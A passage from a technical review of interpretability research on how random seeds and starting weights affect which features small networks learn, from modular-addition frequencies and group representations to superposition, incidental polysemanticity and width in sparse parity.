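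Some of those tries may have been neither Clock nor Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the team's strict threshold for circular embeddings, so the division into two algorithms describes about a third of them. In transformers with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% passed. Some of the rest had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

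Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the seed in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They trained hundreds of networks with the attention rate α fixed at 0 or 1, and ran both of Zhong and colleagues' tests. At α = 1, the networks' scores varied widely despite identical architecture and training settings, with some close to Pizza and others far from it. At α = 0, the scores stayed nearer the Pizza end. The two groups overlapped substantially, and neither test always separated them.

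The settings change the odds, but at α = 1 the seed still makes a large difference to where a network falls. Comparisons between the two attention rates are less clean than those within each rate, because the learning rate and weight decay also differed between them. A wide spread in test scores also doesn't necessarily mean a wide spread in algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute part of the spread in scores to how well a network's frequencies happen to complement one another, which can differ between networks that use the same procedure.

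### Matrices that combine like permutations

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another in the set and every operation can be undone. The six ways of rearranging three cards also form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several groups to take two elements a and b and output their combination ab.

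A representation of a group (a technical term, unrelated to the representations inside a network) assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. If the three cards are placed on the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a movement of the triangle: a turn of 0, 120 or 240 degrees, or a reflection in one of three axes. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and these six matrices are called the standard representation. The sign representation is smaller and uses 1 × 1 matrices, assigning +1 to the turns and −1 to the reflections. These numbers multiply as required, since two reflections make a turn and (−1)·(−1) = 1. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't break up into smaller ones.

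Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks look up the matrices for a and b and multiply them. To score a candidate answer c, the network would then multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the three cards, the standard representation gives the correct answer a score of 2 and the other five 0 or −1. The sign representation gives 1 to the correct answer but also to two wrong ones, so it is useful only as a supplement.

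For addition modulo n, each frequency k is a separate representation, in which adding 1 rotates by k/n of a full circle. The trace is then 2·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is twice the Clock score. In this account, Clock is a special case of a method that works for any finite group, and the free choice of frequency generalizes to a free choice of irreducible representation.

The main experiment used a network with one hidden layer and the group S₅, which consists of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail, 119 hidden neurons belonged to the standard representation and 7 to the sign representation, while 2 were always inactive. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and deleting the remaining 15% didn't change the loss.

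They then trained the network on S₅ with 50 seeds. It learned the sign and standard representations most often, three others less often, and a six-dimensional one never. In most runs it learned two representations, but in some it learned more. They also trained two architectures, a simple network with one hidden layer and a transformer, on seven groups with four seeds each. The learned representations again varied between seeds, even with identical architecture and training data. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, a difference that comes from the architecture, not the seed.

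The variation is less even than in modular addition with a prime modulus, where every frequency is equally likely because renaming the numbers turns any one into any other. No renaming turns a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one, so some representations can be easier to learn than others. The sign representation always came early in training, but Chughtai and colleagues found no simple rule for the rest. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations when a four-dimensional one would have sufficed. They also learned the standard representation more often than a variant of the same size that performs better for the same total weight.

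Chughtai and colleagues use these results to assess the strong and weak forms of universality. The results from the 50 seeds are evidence against the strong form, because the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. The results fit the weak form, in which models implement common principles through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits, because every network seemed to use the same general method.

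The finding that networks trained from different seeds learn different representations does not depend on the proposed algorithm. Researchers can identify a network's representations just by decomposing its weights and scores mathematically, much as a Fourier transform decomposes a wave. The differences between seeds would remain even if the networks used their features in some other way. The case for weak universality, however, requires the networks to share an algorithm, and other researchers soon disputed which algorithm it was.

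### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on the rearrangements of five and six objects and found what they call a coset circuit. Of the 120 rearrangements of five cards, the 24 that leave the first card in place form a smaller group. The 24 that move the first card to position 3 are a coset of that smaller group, as are the 24 that move it to position 5.

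A network can combine rearrangements using cosets alone, without matrices. If b moves the card in position 1 to position 3, and a then moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, the combination moves the first card to position 5. That fact leaves 24 possible answers, and similar facts about a few of the other cards leave only one. A trained network may use different cosets from the ones in this example.

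*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) summarises the dispute as a refutation, in which Stander and colleagues found coset circuits under the same training conditions where Chughtai and colleagues had found matrix multiplication. Both groups had carefully analysed very similar networks.

The mathematics suggests how this could happen. A neuron might respond only to whether a rearrangement moves the first card to position 3. Apart from a constant, its response would lie entirely within the space of functions spanned by the standard representation, so Chughtai and colleagues' decomposition would classify it as a standard neuron. The sign representation also corresponds to cosets, because it separates the even rearrangements from the odd ones. So finding that the weights consist of sign and standard components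 doesn't show whether a network multiplies matrices or checks cosets.

In their strongest test on the network, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the relevant neurons with the exact entries of the matrix for ab, which reduced the loss by 70%. This shows that the matrix for ab is sufficient for the last step, but not how the ReLU neurons compute ab from a and b. Their account of that computation is limited, since only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons lay in the directions for ab and 12% remained unexplained. They suggested that the unexplained part is a by-product of doing multiplication with a ReLU.

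Single neurons could provide better evidence. A researcher could plot how much the first input contributes to a neuron over all 120 rearrangements. If that contribution depends only on where one particular card goes, it will have at most five different values, while a general mixture from the standard representation can have 120. The researcher could also replace the input a with another member of the same coset. This should leave a coset neuron's activity unchanged but would usually alter that of a general mixture. Stander and colleagues used interventions to check their circuit, both removing components and exchanging activity between inputs.

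Alternatively, each team may have been right about its own networks, because different seeds might produce different mechanisms on the same task. To rule this out, someone would have to apply both analyses to the same trained networks, over enough seeds to see whether the conclusion changes from run to run.

### A common scheme for modular addition

In 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that all the solutions to modular addition are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a whole number below 15 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the number must be 14. One can therefore add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, then finding the one number below 15 that fits both results. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset.

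A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. With a modulus of 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six steps, so a neuron that computes it gives the same output for 0, 6 and 12. With a modulus of 67, the same cosine is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, so the neuron's outputs are almost the same. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of similar numbers, and several frequencies together single out one.

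McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming each one is drawn at random. Suppose the correct answer must lead every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with a probability of at least ρ. Then it is sufficient for the number of frequencies m to satisfy

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a lead of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and so did the number that McCracken and colleagues found in their trained networks, for both prime and composite moduli. An exception is the one-hidden-layer network with one-hot inputs, which learns every frequency. The number falls sharply when the network has trainable embeddings or more layers, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

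Their evidence for the scheme is that first-layer neurons are nearly always close to the sum of a cosine in a and a cosine in b with the same frequency. This held across seeds, architectures and training settings. In simple multilayer networks, they could replace every neuron in every layer with fitted cosines without losing accuracy. For transformers, the fit needed additional terms in a + b after the first layer.

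There is strong evidence that the networks learn cosines, but weaker evidence for the theorem as an explanation. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that any sinusoidal neuron meets their definition of acting on approximate cosets, so every cosine neuron confirms it by definition. A more demanding prediction is that networks should favour exact cosets where these exist, and with a modulus of 66 they did learn the corresponding frequencies more often. The extension to permutations is still a conjecture, supported by Stander and colleagues' circuits and not by new experiments.

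### What the common scheme removes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim about Clock and Pizza. They group all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and study what the whole group computes before the ReLU. Each neuron computes approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs and φ and φ′ are the neuron's phases. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the expression becomes

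(cos θ_a + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)·sin φ,

so everything the group computes depends on just two quantities, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. These fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, all four coordinates of the two inputs survive and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

The team downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the disc in both. In each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within the group they examined. Even the network that had served as the example of a Clock did not match the ideal Clock, which has already added the angles before this layer. This part of the reply corrects an earlier claim about a particular network, so it removes a supposed difference between the two networks rather than ignoring a real one.

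They then checked the phases across many networks by recording which input pair activated each neuron most. The main text gives the total as 703 networks across four architectures, but the appendices give 703 for each architecture, which would be 2,812. In transformers with either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close to equal, which implies nearly equal phases. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of distance. Networks that join the two embeddings end to end were between 0.17 and 0.29 from all the others.

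The 99% figure leaves room for small departures from Pizza, though, because a neuron whose two phases differ by 11 degrees has only about 1% of its variance outside the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found such departures with normal attention, where some neurons contained an additional term in a + b, of the kind that Clock requires. The two kinds of transformer were 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity, compared with a maximum of 1.38 between any two architectures. The paper calls this an "extremely strong difference" in a table, but concludes in the text that the two are very close under all metrics.

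The paper also counts the torus and the disc as the same type of solution, because adding the coordinates of the two inputs turns the torus into the disc. But the addition loses information, because pairs of nearly opposite numbers all end up near the centre of the disc, whatever their sum, while on the torus they stay apart. This loss leads to the weak pairs that Zhong and colleagues measured when they reduced a Pizza network to one circle. The broader description therefore leaves out a difference that affects which inputs are hard for a network. That difference comes mainly from the architecture, so we can learn little about seeds from it.

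The common scheme does not remove the variation that clearly comes from the seed. McCracken and colleagues' template begins by taking a small number of "random frequencies", so by design it leaves open which features a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues' recipe likewise works with any sufficient set of representations. Both descriptions can be true of every run because they don't specify the particular frequencies or representations, which differ between runs.

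They can still describe the task, and they make predictions that could fail, for example that a new network will contain cosine neurons with a handful of frequencies. The many networks without circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues set aside would be a good place to test this. But even if deleting frequency 17 ruins one network's accuracy, deleting it would do nothing in a network from another seed if that frequency is missing there, as it may be. The scheme predicts that the second network also depends on a few frequencies, but a researcher would have to look inside it to find out which.

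## How starting weights decide which features share a neuron or a direction

In modular addition, the seed affected which features a network learned. It can also affect which features share a neuron or lie along overlapping directions. This sharing is usually explained by a network having more features than dimensions, as the first toy networks below do. Others have room for every feature, but some features still end up on the same neuron because of the starting weights.

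### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A matrix W compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

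Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. If only feature i is active, the output for another feature j is ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ). The overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, positive when they are less than 90 degrees apart, and negative when they are further apart. With a bias of zero, a positive overlap produces a false signal at output j, while a negative overlap produces none because the ReLU sets the output to zero.

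Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much its errors count in the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When features are active most of the time, the network uses each of its m dimensions to represent one of the most important features and doesn't represent the rest. As features become rarer, they are active at the same time less often, and the network represents more of them in overlapping directions.

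With two hidden dimensions, we can draw each feature's direction as an arrow on a page. Three arrows can form a triangle, as in the earlier example of superposition, and four can form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. No two arrows in either arrangement have a positive overlap, so there is no false signal while only one feature is active. With five arrows, at least two must be less than 90 degrees apart. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the interference. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that, for data in which exactly one feature is active at a time, the arrows of a pentagon should have length 1.17 and the biases should be −0.28. A feature with value 1 then gives 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's.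 A feature with value 0.5 gives 0.40 at its own output and 0 at each neighbour's.

Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite features and left out the rare one.

If the five features are equally important and equally rare, nothing in the data determines their order around the pentagon. There are 12 possible orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and 15 ways to form two opposite pairs and leave one feature out. Which one results depends only on the randomness in training, as with the frequencies in modular addition. Rotating all the arrows together changes neither WᵀW nor any output, so it does not count as a difference. Even after accounting for rotation, two runs are hard to compare in two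 dimensions, because unrelated arrows often lie close together by chance.

The data can greatly reduce the seed's influence on which features share a neuron or a direction. Elhage and colleagues trained several networks on pairs of features that always occurred together, and the networks tended to store the members of a pair in perpendicular directions. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. The team had considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, assuming that each network would group features at random. Their results suggested that correlations in the data strongly influence the grouping, so some groups should recur from run to run.

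### Stuck in a worse arrangement

Gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often stopped at a solution that was not the best. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the error. With five features, one active at a time, it gives an average squared error of 0.067 for two opposite pairs if the network ignores the fifth feature, compared with 0.016 for the pentagon.

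The network doesn't add the fifth feature by lengthening its arrow alone, because that would increase the total error. Suppose the four stored features have arrows of length 1, all biases are zero, and the fifth feature has an arrow of length ε. When the fifth feature has value x, its own output is ε²x, which reduces the squared error by (2ε² − ε⁴)x². But its arrow also overlaps with one or two of the others, which adds ε²x² to the error at their outputs. When those other features are active instead, they produce false signals at the fifth output, which adds the same amount again. With ε = 0.1, the reduction is 0.0199x² and the added error is 0.02x². The added error is larger at every other nonzero length too, so the other arrows and the biases have to change at the same time.

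Training changes all the parameters at once, so a network can move from two pairs of features, with a fifth ignored, to a pentagon that represents all five. This is harder if the ignored feature has a sufficiently negative bias. Its output is then zero on every input, and because a ReLU is flat below zero, small changes to the weights don't affect that output, so it provides no training signal.

Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by training many networks and selecting among them. For a diagram of two features in one dimension, they trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the pentagon experiments, they fitted each network several times and kept the best fit, but also plotted the worse solutions to show where one arrangement becomes better than another. They reported that training was much harder with two hidden dimensions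 than with three. In another experiment, they stored ten features in five neurons, with a ReLU on the hidden layer so that individual neurons mattered. For each network in the published figure, they trained 1,000 and showed the one with the lowest loss, though they said typical solutions were often similar to the best ones.

Choosing the run with the lowest loss is a reasonable way to find which arrangement suits the data best. In that last experiment, it showed that neurons go from storing one feature each to storing several as the features become rarer. But we learn little from it about how often an ordinary run reaches the best arrangement, and someone who trains a single network may find a different one.

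Chen and colleagues studied the path that training takes with six features and two dimensions, again with one feature active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Training can slow down near such a point even if a better solution exists. A pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, compared with 0.048 for a hexagon that stores all six.

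One set of runs started from two opposite pairs plus a little random noise, and another set of 400 runs started from weights sampled by a Bayesian method. The loss repeatedly levelled off at the values calculated for the known arrangements, then dropped suddenly. The arrangements a run visited depended on which version of the two pairs it started near. In some versions, large negative biases keep one or more of the four outputs at zero, so the network stores fewer than four features. Some runs stopped at two, three or four stored features, while others moved on to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a small constant guess for the sixth feature.

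The team never saw a run go from a pentagon to the hexagon, although they say it may happen rarely. The runs had 1,000 training examples, and the team's Bayesian analysis favoured the hexagon above about 600 to 700, so the amount of data was not the obstacle. The sixth feature in a pentagon can easily be in the position described above, with no training signal. For instance, if its arrow has length 0.2 and its bias is −0.3, its overlap with any other arrow is at most 0.23. The biases cancel this overlap completely, so small changes to the arrow don't affect any output.

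Chen and colleagues chose the first set of starting points to make sudden transitions easy to observe, and the second set was not ordinary random initialisation either. The results therefore show that the starting point affects the final arrangement, but not how common each outcome is across ordinary seeds. An experiment posted on a forum in May 2026 gives a first estimate. It used 20 seeds to train a toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions at a single setting. Only about 25% of the runs had the textbook plateau followed by a jump, and around one in five stayed stuck in a worse solution. This is one unreviewed experiment, and five runs out of 20 are too few to estimate the true share precisely.

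### Sharing a neuron when there is room for everyone

The autoencoders described so far had to compress their input. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can share neurons even when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Two features may happen to start with their strongest connections to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections.

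The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses an autoencoder much like the one above, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features and no biases. During training, exactly one feature is active at a time, always with value 1. If Wᵢ now stands for the list of weights that connect feature i to the m neurons, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where the inner sum runs over all features j other than i. The first term is smallest when Wᵢ has length 1, so that the network reproduces the feature correctly. The second penalises false signals at the other outputs. The third is L1 regularisation, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and multiplies the sum by a small number λ.

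L1 regularisation favours features that line up with single neurons. Without it, one could rotate all the feature directions in the hidden layer without raising the loss. With it, a feature of length 1 adds a penalty of λ if it uses one neuron, but 2λ if it is spread evenly over four, with a weight of ½ on each. The team also found that noise in the neurons can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

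If we ignore interference for now, the absolute size a of each non-zero weight in Wᵢ changes as follows, up to a constant factor:

da/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)·a − λ

The first part makes large weights grow faster, while the second shrinks every weight by the same amount. Suppose ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9 and λ = 0.01. A weight of 0.12 then grows at a rate of 0.002, and a weight of 0.08 shrinks at the same rate. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), here 0.1. It rises as the feature's length approaches 1, so more weights fall below it until only one remains. The weight that started largest is the most likely to remain, much as a well-placed frequency is in modular addition. In a reply to a reader, Lecomte reported that all the weights in the team's collision experiments ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1.

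### Counting the collisions

Random initial weights make every neuron equally likely to be a feature's strongest. The chance that two given features have the same strongest neuron is therefore 1/m, since whichever neuron the first one has, the second has it with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and expected values add up even when the events are related, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

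n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5. To get the chance of no collision at all, place the features one at a time. The second must avoid one neuron, the third must avoid two, and so on:

(1 − 1/1,000)·(1 − 2/1,000)·…·(1 − 99/1,000) ≈ 0.006

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there is only a 0.6% chance that every feature starts closest to a different neuron. The same calculation gives a group of 23 people about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

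Two features that start on the same neuron don't always keep sharing it. If their weights on the neuron have the same sign, their overlap is positive and each produces a false signal at the other's output. Training then shrinks both weights until at least one feature has to use another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the final ReLU removes it. The neuron can settle at +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and the network reproduces both perfectly, so the loss is the same as if each had its own neuron. Since the signs are opposite half the time, about n(n − 1)/(4m) neurons should end up with two features.

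| Neurons for 100 features | Expected colliding pairs at the start | Chance of no collision | Expected pairs that stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | practically 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.25 |

The team trained the network on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons, as predicted, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. By this formula, a network with 4,096 neurons should still have about four polysemantic ones, even though it has 16 neurons per feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

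The seed determines which features share a neuron. In a network with 1,000 neurons, a given pair of features has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing one, so a pair that shares a neuron in one run will almost certainly be separate in a run with a different seed. A researcher who found a neuron that responds to both dogs and aeroplanes might look for something the two have in common, even though they share the neuron only because of the starting weights.

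### Where real training differs

The estimate depends on only one feature being active at a time. If a neuron stores one feature as +1 and another as −1, and both are active with value 1, the signals cancel and the network loses both. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The team agreed that the assumption mattered, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. If two features are each active independently on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, so the pressure to separate them would be weak. The exchange ended without an experiment to test whether that pressure could still separate them over a long training run.

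Neurons in the team's model can take negative values, so two features can share a neuron by using opposite signs. An ordinary ReLU neuron can't go below zero, so features sharing one would have to be distinguished another way. The report suggests that the network might use context to distinguish them if they never occur in the same kind of input. L1 regularisation on activations, which favours individual neurons, is also uncommon in ordinary training, though activation functions may have a similar effect.

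The formula also simplifies by treating every neuron as equally likely to represent each feature. Real features can resemble one another, and the same random weights may then put similar features near the same neuron more often than chance would. The neuron that starts with an advantage for a feature also may not end up representing it. The team has strong theoretical results for how a feature narrows down to one neuron without interference, but not for the full process with all three terms of the loss. The formula therefore describes their toy network well but is only a rough guide to why collisions happen in other networks.

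### Changing the start to separate the features

If the starting point causes some of the sharing, a different starting point should reduce it. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried this before Lecomte and colleagues published their account. Jermyn and colleagues used data with 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, and compressed these into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features from those numbers. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic, meaning that it represents a single feature, if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed response to all 512.

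They first varied the learning rate, the size of the training steps. The networks reached practically the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were almost monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The team suspects that these solutions lie in separate valleys of the loss, because otherwise the mix of neurons would have kept changing after the loss levelled off.

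In these networks, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore lowered all the initial biases by 1. With this change alone, no neuron would have been active at the start, so none would have received a training signal. So they also added a small weight decay on the biases, which gradually moved them towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final solution.

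With a negative starting bias, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar or slightly lower loss. The size of the bias made little difference below about −0.125, but the effect faded quickly as the bias approached zero. A plausible reason is that a neuron with a negative bias initially responds only to the few features its random weights match best, whereas one with a bias near zero responds to about half of all features, and training can strengthen any of them.

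The team compared this with L1 regularisation on the neurons' activity, which at best gave about as many monosemantic neurons, with a slightly higher loss. L1 regularisation reduces polysemanticity here but helps to cause it in Lecomte and colleagues' model. In both cases it encourages each feature to use few neurons, which separates most features but can still leave a few sharing a neuron by accident.

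Some polysemantic neurons remained whatever the starting bias. There were 65 with inputs of 64 numbers, 33 with inputs of 32, and 130 with inputs of 128. Together they computed a simple linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs, so they were useful to the network and not just a result of unlucky starting weights. The method was also less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to output absolute values. On that task, a negative starting bias was enough only when combined with a high learning rate or a slower decay, and the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

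With 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, the networks with negative starting biases did slightly worse than the others, but with more than 512 neurons they did slightly better. When features were common enough that about 128 were active at once, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

Jermyn and colleagues changed the distribution they drew the starting biases from, whereas changing the seed only gives a new draw from the same distribution. Their results are good evidence that changing the starting point can lead a network to an equally accurate solution with very different neurons, but they don't measure how much networks trained from two ordinary seeds would differ.

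### Reading a polysemantic neuron

A shortage of neurons forces some of them to be polysemantic. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses how a network divides limited capacity between features, and notes that polysemanticity also has other causes. Incidental collisions are one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also be polysemantic without a shortage or an accident, because the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons store one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and each has a full dimension to itself, but both neurons still respond to both features.

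*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews a hypothesis that noise during training, such as dropout, can also make features share neurons. The noise encourages a network to keep copies of a feature in several neurons, which then have to represent other features too. Sometimes a neuron seems to represent two features but represents only one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in language models that seem to mix two concepts but may be responding to a word form that both share. For example, a neuron that is active for river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

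Training with more seeds can separate some of these explanations. If the same two features share a neuron in run after run, something common to the runs must be responsible, such as a shared word or the fact that the features never occur together. If the pairs change from run to run, randomness in training determines them, but the network may still have too few dimensions for its features. For example, five interchangeable features in two dimensions would swap positions from seed to seed.

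To test whether a shortage of neurons forced features to share them, a researcher can look for an equally accurate network of the same size with fewer polysemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues trained such networks by starting from negative biases, which showed that most of the sharing in their other networks was avoidable. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the sharing was necessary, because the new runs may also have got stuck in a worse arrangement.

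## Why the seed matters most in small networks, and where that rule fails

Several of the effects described so far weaken as networks get wider. Collisions between features become rarer, and the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained covered every frequency. A simple sampling argument explains why width should have this effect, but its assumptions don't hold for every network.

### Counting the features a network covers

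Suppose K features are equally useful, and each neuron settles on one of them at random, independently of the other neurons. A neuron misses any given feature with probability 1 − 1/K, so all m neurons miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ᵐ. The average number of different features in the network is therefore

K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵐ).

Addition modulo 23 has K = 11 frequencies. With 10 neurons, the chance that a given frequency is missing is (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.386, so the network has 11 × 0.614 ≈ 6.8 frequencies on average. With 512 neurons, that chance is about 6 in 10²².

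| Neurons | Average number of frequencies, out of 11 | Chance that a given frequency is present | Chance that all 11 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 61% | 0 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 91% | 30% |
| 50 | 10.9 | 99.1% | 91% |
| 100 | 11.0 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The third column also gives the reappearance probability, the chance that a feature found in one run will appear in another run with a new seed. Two networks with 10 neurons share about 4.2 frequencies on average, and each has about 2.6 that the other lacks. Two networks with 100 neurons will nearly always have the same 11 frequencies.

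The full coverage that He and colleagues observed agrees with this calculation but is a weak test of it, since almost any rule that spreads 512 neurons over the 11 frequencies would reach all of them. Counting the neurons at each frequency would be more informative. If each neuron's frequency is independent of the others, there should be about 47 neurons per frequency, with a standard deviation of 6.5. A much more even division would suggest that the neurons influence one another.

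Independence is less plausible in a narrow network. Neurons with the same frequency need evenly spread phases to cancel each other's unwanted terms, and ten neurons divided among seven frequencies are too few for that. He and colleagues say their patterns appear as long as the network is wide enough. The figure of 6.8 is therefore what random sampling would give, and a real 10-neuron network might differ.

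### Width as repeated draws

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied sparse parity, a task on which narrow networks often fail. The task can be pictured as a light bulb and n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of these always changes its state. The network has to learn to predict the bulb's state from examples of switch positions and the resulting state. This extends XOR to many inputs, most of which are irrelevant. It is hard because any group of fewer than k switches, even relevant ones, gives no information about the bulb. With three relevant switches out of 200, there are 1,313,400 possible triples.

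The team trained two-layer ReLU networks on problems with 50 to 300 switches, of which three or four were relevant. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the training set from 100 to a million examples, and trained 50 networks at each combination, for about 200,000 runs in total. A run counted as successful if its error on 10,000 new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

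For some training set sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Extra width never clearly reduced it. The few drops were small enough to be chance, such as one from 98% to 96%, a difference of one run in 50. Surprisingly, more data sometimes made success less likely.

Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit of width as a parallel search. Each neuron starts with its own random weights, and a few happen to start in a good position. If each neuron independently has a chance q of being lucky, the chance that a network with m neurons has at least one lucky neuron is

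1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

One of their initialisation schemes makes q easy to calculate. Each neuron starts connected to only two randomly chosen switches, and we can call it lucky if both are relevant. With three relevant switches out of 200, there are 3 lucky pairs among 19,900, so q is about 0.00015. A network with 1,000 neurons then has a 14% chance of containing a lucky one, and one with 10,000 has a 78% chance. Reaching 99% takes about 30,500 neurons.

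A lucky neuron has an easier problem because it only has to find the remaining relevant switches. The team proved for a similar set-up that the first training step affects a lucky neuron's weights for those switches more than its weights for irrelevant ones, so the neuron needs fewer examples to tell the two kinds apart. The formula is only a rough guide to the success rate, because the proof requires several lucky neurons with suitable biases, and the networks could also succeed from ordinary initial weights, where every neuron is connected to every switch and luck is a matter of degree.

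A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence that the initial weights matter. The team trained a network with 100 neurons on 50 switches, five of them relevant, again starting each neuron with two connections. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their initial values and retrained them, with new seeds for the rest of the training. The error fell quickly, but most five-neuron networks with fresh random weights did much worse. By the strict definition above, the original network had only a 56% chance of containing at least one lucky neuron, so partly lucky neurons probably help too.

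In this task, the seed mainly affects whether a network succeeds. Any fully accurate network must depend on the same k switches, although its neurons may combine them differently. In modular addition, most seeds can lead to success, but the networks learn different frequencies. Discarding failed runs would hide the seed's effect in the first task, and recording only accuracy would hide its effect in modular addition.

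### Large and small starting weights

The sampling argument assumes that training gives each neuron a useful feature. This depends partly on the size of the initial weights, because a network's output involves products of weights. A tiny change to large weights can therefore alter the output as much as a big change to small ones.

Consider two interchangeable features with strengths a and b. Each adds the cube of its strength to the output, much as an aligned frequency contributes α²·β when neurons square their input. We subtract the initial output, so the network starts at 0 and has to reach 1. Gradient descent then changes the strengths as follows, where e is the remaining error:

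da/dt = 3e·a²

db/dt = 3e·b²

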